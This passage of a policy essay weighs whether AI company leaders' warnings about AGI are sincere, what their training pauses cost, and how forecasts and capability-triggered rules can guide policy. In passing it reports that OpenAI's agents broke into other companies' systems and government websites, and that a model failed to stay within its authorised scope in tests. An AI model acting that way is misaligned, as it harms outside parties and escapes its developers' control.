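The details of the proposals give mixed evidence about whether the companies aim to shut out rivals. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders most and give Meta or xAI time to catch up, which a leader with that aim would have little reason to want. But Hassabis's tests would also cover downloadable models, many of which come from Google's competitors. Anthropic supports export controls that hurt Chinese companies. It also did not sign a July open letter defending downloadable models, although Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it has never advocated banning them.

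If the warnings are a form of advertising, they should be loudest when a company has something to sell. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". His September essay came after Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out the tension at the time. But the finished prospectus was milder than the essay, and Amodei announced his most restrictive steps eleven days after the shares began trading. A company that expected a training delay to attract investors would have announced it before the sale. After a volatile first week, the shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, but one day's trading can't show whether they liked it.

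Finally, companies might be shifting the blame for their own security failures. If so, they would start calling for regulation after an incident and describe it as a problem with the technology or the whole industry. OpenAI fits this best, because it endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" a week after disclosing what its agents had done. Amodei and Hassabis fit less well, because Amodei was urging lawmakers to act in June, before the incident, and Hassabis had spent months quietly building support for his watchdog. Amodei did write that every AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which spreads the responsibility, but he also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

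These explanations can be true together. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that AI company leaders may be trying to fool the public about a danger that is nevertheless real.

### What the pauses cost

Actions that cost money should distinguish the explanations better than essays do, unless the company had other reasons to take them.

| When in 2026 | Action | Other reasons for it |
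|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into other companies' systems |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its own models had caused security incidents |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents had followed |
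| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Releasing an unreliable model could bring lawsuits |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models | Better security protects its models from theft |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of alarm about the future. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. But any company whose software had just broken into other businesses would have to fix its security before carrying on, whatever its leaders thought about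 superintelligence. OpenAI began releasing Astra two weeks after the August announcement.

OpenAI's claim that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" is plausible, but the pause too followed security failures, including unauthorised access to government websites. It was still unclear in early December whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales, but a cautious software company would do the same with any product that exceeded its limits.

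Anthropic's November delay is more informative because Amodei says no incident caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply revenue of about $69 billion a year. If the next model would raise that by a quarter (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $2 billion. That would be a lot to spend just for appearances, though it is small compared with what Anthropic had just raised in its share offering. The cost may be lower, because smaller research projects continue and the company had two new models to sell.

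Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities for 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow, but for now it is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as the proposed law would require, total between a year and a year and a half. The proposed law, unlike the voluntary wait, could therefore provide roughly the time that Amodei said in September he needed.

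The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested, giving up shares he would have received by staying. Anthropic's public offering followed about ten weeks later. His sacrifice makes it hard to believe that he was advertising for the company, although his public resignation also brought him attention. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believes what he says, but he could still be wrong.

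### Companies that play the danger down

If warning about AI were simply good for business, more large technology companies would do it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has publicly disagreed with Amodei's warnings since 2025, and Zuckerberg sees no need for a general slowdown. A company that sells chips or advertising has little to gain from frightening its customers or legislators.

A company that warns about the dangers of AI can also lose business as a result, because it can't be sure that a government it persuades will respond with the rules it wanted. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials, the US government issued an export-control order that froze sales of the company's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

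So the general claim that fear sells can't be right, but caution may still benefit a company that has built its reputation on it. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's hires came because of some responsible practice, and that competitors become interested in the practice when they hear this. A warning can strengthen that reputation, even if the same warning from Nvidia would only unsettle its shareholders.

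Amodei also described coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, asking for it hardly goes against Anthropic's interest, whereas slowing down alone does go against it, because a competitor may use the time to catch up. A listener should therefore give much more weight to what a company does by itself than to what it asks a government to impose on everyone.

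### The case that the race is the threat

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject the forecast behind the calls. They call the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless" and think any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse should be minuscule. They mainly criticize a paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and rapidly become superhuman. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress also depends on hardware, data and training environments, among other things, and that any of these could hold it back, as could a missing discovery in cognitive science. They also argue that nobody has a precise roadmap to AGI, because anyone who had one would already have built it.

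The possibility of bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt the 2028 date, and it fits Anthropic's finding that its models were still worse than researchers at choosing what to work on. But the critics move from "highly uncertain" to "vanishingly slim" without evidence for the second, and not knowing what AGI requires doesn't show that it is far away. They also ask why human-built machines should be able to design something more intelligent than people. Engineers have long built programs that beat them at chess, and much recent progress in AI came from training larger models without anyone first working out how the new abilities would arise.

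Their account of the Hugging Face incident is stronger. They object to descriptions of the models as having "gone rogue", because OpenAI, unlike its models, can bear responsibility. OpenAI had removed many safeguards and supervised its agents badly, which undermines any attempt to present the incident as something the technology did to the company. But Amodei's worry remains, since a more capable system could do more damage after the same negligence, whether or not it had anything like an intention.

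Hattiangadi and colleagues are worried about climate change. They expect AI to account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the additional demand, even though emissions need to fall by 18% before the end of the decade. Only part of that energy goes to the race for AGI, because ordinary chatbots and coding tools use it too. Still, the emissions give even people who think AGI is a century away a reason to slow the race down.

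### A statement against a disputed interest

How much a warning should count depends partly on whether it helps or hurts the speaker, and listeners can't agree on which it does. Suppose a listener gives a 20% probability to the claim that companies will soon build AI too dangerous to develop at the present speed. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that if warning hurts a company, its leader warns 60% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If warning helps the company, the figures are 90% and 80%.

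| Chance that alarm hurts the speaker | Warning if true | Warning if false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 66% | 24% | 2.75 | 41% |
| 50% | 75% | 45% | 1.67 | 29% |
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 22% |

False warnings come mostly from speakers who profit from them, so even a one-in-five chance that the speaker profits cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. A listener who puts that chance at 50% ends up much closer to the bottom row than to the top one. Amodei's essays belong somewhere in the middle rows, and OpenAI's statements after its own security failures belong lower. Musk's three words, followed by a remark that research would hardly slow, belong near the bottom.

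Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay soon after reading it, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essay itself. Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's six-week delay add more, because each involved a sacrifice that no incident had forced. They mainly show that some insiders are sincere, not that those insiders forecast well. Amodei's prediction about AI writing code was right about the direction, but its timeline was too short by a factor of about two or more. If his forecast for the swarm is off by the same factor, the swarm becomes possible between September 2027 and September 2028, or later.

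## Whether policy should depend on a probability of AGI

A reader who discounts every forecast to account for the forecaster's interests still ends up with some probability that AGI will come soon. Some critics think governments shouldn't base policy on such a probability at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. They were not writing about when AGI will arrive, so it isn't obvious how much of their case applies to AGI dates. They also have a stake in the answer, because they write a newsletter on the view that AI is a normal technology and, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, plan to publish a book about it in 2027. But they give their reasoning, so readers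 can check each step.

### Why extinction estimates are weak

An insurer who estimates that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident can justify the figure with the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but they think extinction by AI is much further from past experience than a war or an election.

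When an event has no past cases, forecasters can sometimes calculate its probability from theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can estimate how often very large asteroids hit from the relation between size and impact frequency. Physicists can work out, partly from nuclear tests, how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power AGI needs, usually based on the assumption that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimate doesn't help anyone judge whether people could control AGI.

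That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

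The wording of the question can matter even more. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. The researchers later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to give the probability as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

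Narayanan and Kapoor finish by arguing that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, it has to justify the ban to the people who would have used them. An expert estimate that the risk is 3% isn't a justification unless the experts can show how they arrived at that number.

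### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

When forecasters disagree, people can often score their past forecasts and trust whoever has done best. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. Their main example uses the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 100% chance scores 0, and one who gave it 1% scores about −4.6.

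Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. G therefore overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand.

G scores almost as well as F. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and when such an event doesn't happen, as is nearly always the case, G scores at most about 0.01 points worse than F. F's average advantage is about 0.000025 points per question, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by several tenths of a point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would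 take about a trillion.

The number of questions needed is so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Roughly 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts would imply that about ten of these 1,000 events will happen, when the true average is about five. The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, so the argument still holds.

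Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates of rare events upwards. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so one who is unsure has a reason to choose a higher number. But this need not distort a policy decision. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in 10,000 gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for comparing costs and benefits.

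### Ten per cent or sixty

Forecasts of AGI usually differ by much less than a factor of 100. For example, one person might give AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and another 60%. Scoring can quickly separate forecasters who differ this much. Suppose two people answer a dozen unrelated questions, one always saying 10% and the other always 60%, and one of them has the true probability. That person will get the better log score more than 97% of the time.

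AGI will arrive for the first time at most once, so forecasters can't build a track record on that question. They can answer many questions about what AI will do next year, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at answering those questions is evidence of skill at answering similar ones. It is less clear whether that skill extends to forecasting AGI.

The lack of a reference class is still a problem for forecasting AGI dates, but a smaller one. Researchers can extend measured trends in test scores or computing power, even though they disagree about how long the trends will last. Changing the wording of an AGI question moves the answers by ten or fifteen years, which is a large shift but far smaller than a factor of 750,000. As titotal points out, the probability of extinction has no natural lower limit, so a guess can be wrong by almost any factor, whereas few people now put the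 chance of AGI within 20 years as low as one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to AGI forecasts mainly because of how they define AGI. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to matter for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers. But they also wrote that if they believed the forecast in its ordinary sense, they would support making a safe transition to AGI "a global priority". So they don't reject every policy that rests on a probability of AGI, but they want to know what the forecast counts as AGI.

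An official could ask for the probability of the outcome a policy is meant to address, rather than the probability of AGI. A finance ministry might ask how likely it is that a tenth of office workers will lose their jobs within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest forecasts of this kind, on labour markets or military spending, though they warn that such outcomes are harder to define than a test score.

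Agreement on how likely AGI is by a given date would help with unemployment insurance, but it would leave most of the dispute about preventing a catastrophe unresolved. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, but estimates of the chance that it then causes a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 20%. The combined probability would still range from 0.04% to 8%, a factor of 200.

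### Whether ignorance favours leaving AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and consider such restrictions likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, who commented on their essay, asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He also thought policies should do more good than harm whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

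*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same models, and one flaw will expose them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Researchers outside those companies would also lose the access they need to study safety. These effects are plausible, but no reference class or theory lets us calculate whether they outweigh the benefits of restriction. By the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to extinction forecasts, they are too confident about restrictions.

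*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes the related argument that people who dismiss the risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think society should ignore a non-negligible risk. A government that leaves AI alone because forecasts are unreliable is still making a choice, and cost-benefit analysis supports that choice only if the probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. That position is coherent, but it rests on a moral view about coercion and doesn't depend on their criticisms of forecasting.

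Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities more directly. She worked for Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she too had an interest in forecasting, which she disclosed. She mainly argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" that readers understand very differently.

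In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worried person had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs to 10.2%. These probabilities show where the two disagreed before the attack and how much it changed each person's estimate.

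The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a starting estimate of at least one in 100,000, so the sceptic can't have started at one in a million. This helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus, the probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still publishing articles saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a probability can be useful to a government even though nobody could derive it from a theory, but one success proves little, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of political events.

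### When the number changes the decision

Suppose a government is considering two policies, each of which would prevent 50 units of damage if AGI comes soon and do nothing otherwise. A small office that tests advanced AI models costs 1, and a licensing system that restricts who may build them costs 20. (All these numbers are invented.) A policy pays when

probability × damage prevented > cost

The threshold probability is therefore the cost divided by the damage prevented. It is 1/50, or 2%, for the testing office and 20/50, or 40%, for licensing.

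| Probability that AGI comes soon | Average gain from the testing office | Average gain from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | −19.5 |
| 5% | 1.5 | −17.5 |
| 30% | 14 | −5 |
| 40% | 19 | 0 |
| 60% | 29 | 10 |

Suppose one minister puts the probability of AGI at 5% and another puts it at 40%. Their disagreement doesn't affect which policies they should adopt. Both should open the testing office, and neither has a reason to introduce licensing, which is worth introducing only above 40%. If the second minister's estimate rose to 60%, that minister would have a reason to introduce licensing and the first still would not.

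The same numbers also give the value of better information. At a 30% probability, licensing loses 5 on average, so the government doesn't introduce it and gains nothing. If the government could learn in advance whether AGI was coming soon, it would introduce licensing only in the 30% of cases where it was, and would gain 50 − 20 = 30 in each of them. That averages 9 across all cases, which is the most the government should pay for the information. For the testing office, the same information would be worth only 0.7, because it would only save the cost of 1 in the 70% of cases where the office isn't needed.

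Real forecasts are far less informative than that. The executive from the earlier example would say "soon" 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing "soon" raises the government's estimate from 30% to about 34%, which is still below the threshold, and hearing "not soon" lowers it. The government wouldn't introduce licensing in either case, so the executive's opinion is worth nothing for this decision, even though it is evidence. The disinterested expert's "soon" would raise the estimate to 60%, where licensing gains 10 on average. The expert would say "soon" 35% of the time, so asking is worth 3.5.

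The executive's forecast could still matter to a government whose own estimate was already close to the 40% threshold. A forecast of "soon" would raise any estimate between 36% and 40% above the threshold, and "not soon" would lower any estimate between 40% and about 73% below it.

Some people argue that AGI is at least likely enough to justify action. *The basic argument for AI safety* has as a premise that anyone reasonably uncertain should give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. A critic replies that the prior probability for any particular decade is very small. The premise may also reflect what titotal calls humility bias. For example, someone who knows little about a supervolcano might, out of modesty, give it a 5% chance of erupting within 50 years, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. In any case, a 1% chance is too low to justify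 even the testing office in the table, which would have to prevent more than 100 units of damage to be worthwhile at that probability.

The size of the damage is often harder to defend than the probability. If licensing would prevent 2,000 units of damage instead of 50, the probability needed to justify it falls from 40% to 1%. Counting all the generations that would never be born after human extinction can make the damage so large that almost any probability would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Two officials who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive may instead disagree about how bad the outcome would be, which a forecast of the date can't settle.

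The forecast must also describe what happens without the policy. Another reader of their essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect if it threatened Earth. The chance of an impact is then almost zero, but deflection is still necessary. Similarly, someone who gives AGI a low probability because they expect governments to slow it down has not shown that a slowdown is unnecessary. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts avoid this problem by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

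An official who deeply distrusts the probabilities might prefer a rule that doesn't use them. Economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses this distinction for extinction caused by AI. One common rule for uncertainty is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 50 without licensing and a cost of 20 with it, so an official following this rule would choose licensing. They would also choose any fully effective policy that cost less than 50 over having no policy. Refusing to use a probability can therefore lead to more restriction.

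### Who pays for a mistake

If the probability of AGI is 30%, a government that introduces licensing has a 70% chance of wasting 20, an expected loss of 14. A government that doesn't introduce it has a 30% chance of missing a net gain of 30, an expected loss of 9. Doing without licensing therefore has the lower expected loss, but this comparison treats the two losses as if they fell on the same people.

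If the government introduces licensing and AGI doesn't come, the policy mostly hurts start-ups, developers of freely available models, and the people who would have used their products. Large AI companies may even gain from having fewer rivals. If the government does nothing and AGI arrives, workers might lose their jobs or hospitals might suffer cyberattacks, including in countries that had no say in the decision, while the owners of AI companies would have kept the profits.

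A government might therefore give extra weight to harm that falls on people who had no say. If it counts that harm double, the 50 units become 100 and the threshold for licensing falls from 40% to 20%, so a probability of 30% is high enough to justify licensing. This judgement about fairness changes the decision as much as a large change in the forecast would.

Officials don't feel the two kinds of error equally either. In the 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues point out that a failure to prepare would be vivid and easy to blame on someone, while nobody can count the innovations that a bad regulation prevented. This gives officials a reason to regulate too much. But a minister who pays for preparation today may leave office long before anyone benefits, which is a reason to prepare too little.

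### Policies that suit any date

The RAND report sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. A robust policy is worth adopting whether AGI arrives soon, late or never, while a timeline-contingent policy is worth adopting only if AGI arrives within a certain period.

| Policy | When it makes sense, according to Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of AI progress, international forums | Whatever the date |
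| Support for AI research, infrastructure and training | Whatever the date |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | If AGI comes soon |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before acting | If AGI comes late |

Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against planning for an early date. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators will have to improvise. If governments prepare and it arrives in 2050 instead, they will have hired experts and built testing centres too early, but both would still be useful. The arguments against early planning are that money spent on a speculative scenario can't go to present problems, and that hasty rules can hold back research, including work on defences against AI misuse. The claim that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared can also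 justify almost any amount of spending if nobody sets a limit.

They propose putting the robust policies first and stating openly which others depend on a date. That is sensible, but a robust policy has to be worth its cost in every scenario, not just do some good in each. A team of 50 government experts probably meets that standard. A vast testing centre probably doesn't, because it could sit idle for 20 years.

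Support for AI research and infrastructure is the most doubtful item on the robust list. Someone who expects dangerous AGI soon may want the government to spend less on speeding it up, and someone who expects AI to disappoint may think the subsidies are a waste. It is also the item that would most please AI companies, whose language models drafted most of the RAND report. Sarma and colleagues had to correct references to nonexistent papers and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. But there is no sign that the models slanted the list, and American policy researchers were recommending such support long before language models could write.

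In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at a similar list from a different starting point. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. They describe three groups of policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- **Protecting institutions:** support the free press and fair labour markets, which other shocks threaten too.
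- **Building knowledge:** pay for research on AI risks, require developers of high-stakes systems to be more open, and hire technical experts in government.
- **Preparing for harm:** set up early warning systems, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders use AI.

Their remaining group of policies includes promoting both competition and the release of models that anyone can download. They admit that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now. This recommendation depends on a probability, just as licensing does. It makes sense if uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely in the near future, but much less sense if the probability is 40%.

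People with very different forecasts seem to agree on much of the robust list. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of the *AI 2027* team, and Kapoor's abstract reports substantial agreement on policy priorities despite fundamental disagreement about the long run. A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor writes in *AI is not normal technology* that their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal. Lawyers call it an incompletely theorized agreement when people support the same rule for different reasons. The peer-reviewed paper *Bridging the gap* proposed using this idea in AI policy to bring together researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects.

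Agreement hasn't produced much action on resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the need for legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government finds difficult, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They add that such restrictions are satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

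Even robust policies depend somewhat on when AGI arrives, because they take time to build. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper by the Institute for Law & AI, assumes only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. It argues that governments must start now because they need years to build the capacity to govern it. But capacity that takes five years to build will come too late for AGI that arrives in two. Suppose an official gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 30% chance of arriving in the five years after that, and an executive persuades the official to swap the two numbers. AGI now looks closer, but a programme that takes five years to build has become less valuable, because the chance that AGI arrives in the second five years, when the programme would be ready, has fallen from 30% to 10%. The official should therefore look for a policy that takes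 less time to build.

### A private number or a public one

Suppose a minister privately believes there is a 50% chance of AGI soon, partly because of confidential briefings from AI companies, but can support only 15% with published evidence. The testing office is worthwhile at either probability. Licensing is worthwhile at 50%, where it produces an average gain of 5, but not at 15%, where it produces an average loss of 12.5.

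The case for using the private number is that the minister's job is to protect people, and ignoring good information would be negligent. Governments often act on information they can't publish, especially about military threats. If the briefings included test results for a dangerous unreleased model, few people would want the minister to wait for peer review.

But the minister's private estimate may only reflect who has had access to the minister. AI companies can afford more private briefings than their critics can, and nobody outside the room can check what the companies say. If officials act on beliefs they don't have to defend, companies gain more from lobbying in private. A rule that officials must publish their reasons would push companies to release the evidence behind their claims, and sceptics could then examine it. The European Commission's 2025 forecast did not meet this standard,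 since the Commission could name people who agreed with it but had no evaluation of its own. In 2003 the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons that the public could not check, and the intelligence was wrong.

A public justification isn't enough, because an official can defend a claim well without believing it. Robert Cooper of DARPA made a persuasive public case to Congress about the Japanese threat, although he had seen for himself that Japan was behind. So an official who relies on a forecast should both believe it and be able to defend it.

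Some government measures need a stronger public case than others. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs a better justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or avoids the normal process of making laws. An emergency order that bans companies from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it has all three features, while a law that pays for a government testing office has at most the first.

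They point to the American government's attempts to control encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals hide from the police. The government limited exports, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the example is one-sided, because the feared harm was of a familiar kind and the government could reverse its policy later, whereas a government that waits too long to restrict a dangerous AI system may be unable to correct the mistake.

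Narayanan and Kapoor's standard also leaves out the people whom AI development puts at risk. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AGI will come soon and be dangerous, but they can equally reject the belief that it won't. If companies build it anyway, they impose a risk on people who reject the second belief and never agreed to bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state must justify forbidding something, whereas a company needn't justify building it. But governments already require drug makers to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Whether AI companies should carry a similar burden depends on whether building advanced AI is more like publishing software or testing a drug on the public. That is a moral and legal question, and estimating the probability of AGI can't settle it.

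An official can use both numbers for different purposes. The minister with a private estimate of 50% can use it to decide what to investigate, and has good reason to fund independent tests of what the companies said. The same estimate can justify spending the ministry's own budget on cheap preparations that a successor could cancel. But before forcing anyone to stop building something, the minister should have evidence that other people can examine. If some of that evidence must stay secret, a legislative committee or a judge with access to the files can examine it on the public's behalf.

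## Rules triggered by capabilities instead of dates

Officials can agree on what should happen if a dangerous AI system appears even if they disagree about how likely AGI is. They can write a rule that takes effect when a system shows a specified ability, or when a company trains it with a specified amount of computing power, whatever the year. Someone who expects such a system in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both support the rule, because each thinks it will apply at the right time.

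### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until those safeguards are ready. Karnofsky had helped METR develop this proposal. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

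Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The rule's trigger, which he calls a tripwire, would be the ability to give someone with perhaps $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only if determined users couldn't get the advice out of it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) later proposed six abilities that might deserve such rules.

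The most direct test would be to ask novices to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't guide a novice, but a good score doesn't establish that it can, because answering questions is easier than the real task. So the questions can show that a model is far from the tripwire, but not that it has reached it.

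Conditional rules appeal to sceptics because they cost little if the danger never comes. In the earlier invented example, licensing cost 20 and prevented 50 units of damage if AGI came soon, so it was worthwhile only if *p*, the probability of AGI coming soon, was above 40%. Suppose the government instead spends 1 on tests and introduces licensing only if they show AGI is close. If the tests are perfect, the average gain is 30*p* − 1, so this policy is worthwhile when *p* is above about 3%.

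Real tests make mistakes. Suppose they give warning in time in only half the cases where AGI is coming, and raise a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it isn't. The average gain is then

15*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 1 = 17*p* − 3

and the plan is worthwhile only above about 18%. That is still much less than 40%, but the decision depends on a forecast again, and it depends on one more the worse the tests are.

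### What sets off the existing rules

Legislators have mostly tied rules to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a cruder trigger than its capabilities. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What sets it off | Who measures it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
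| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The developer, which must notify the European Commission | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious incidents; larger ones must also publish and follow a safety framework |
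| OpenAI's framework, "Critical" level for cybersecurity | The ability to attack well-protected systems without human help | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons | Anthropic | Stricter safeguards, or a pause if they weren't ready |

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, and outsiders can estimate the amount. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year (an assumed rate), then in two years a model trained with about 10²⁵ operations could be as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. SB 53 would not cover the newer model.

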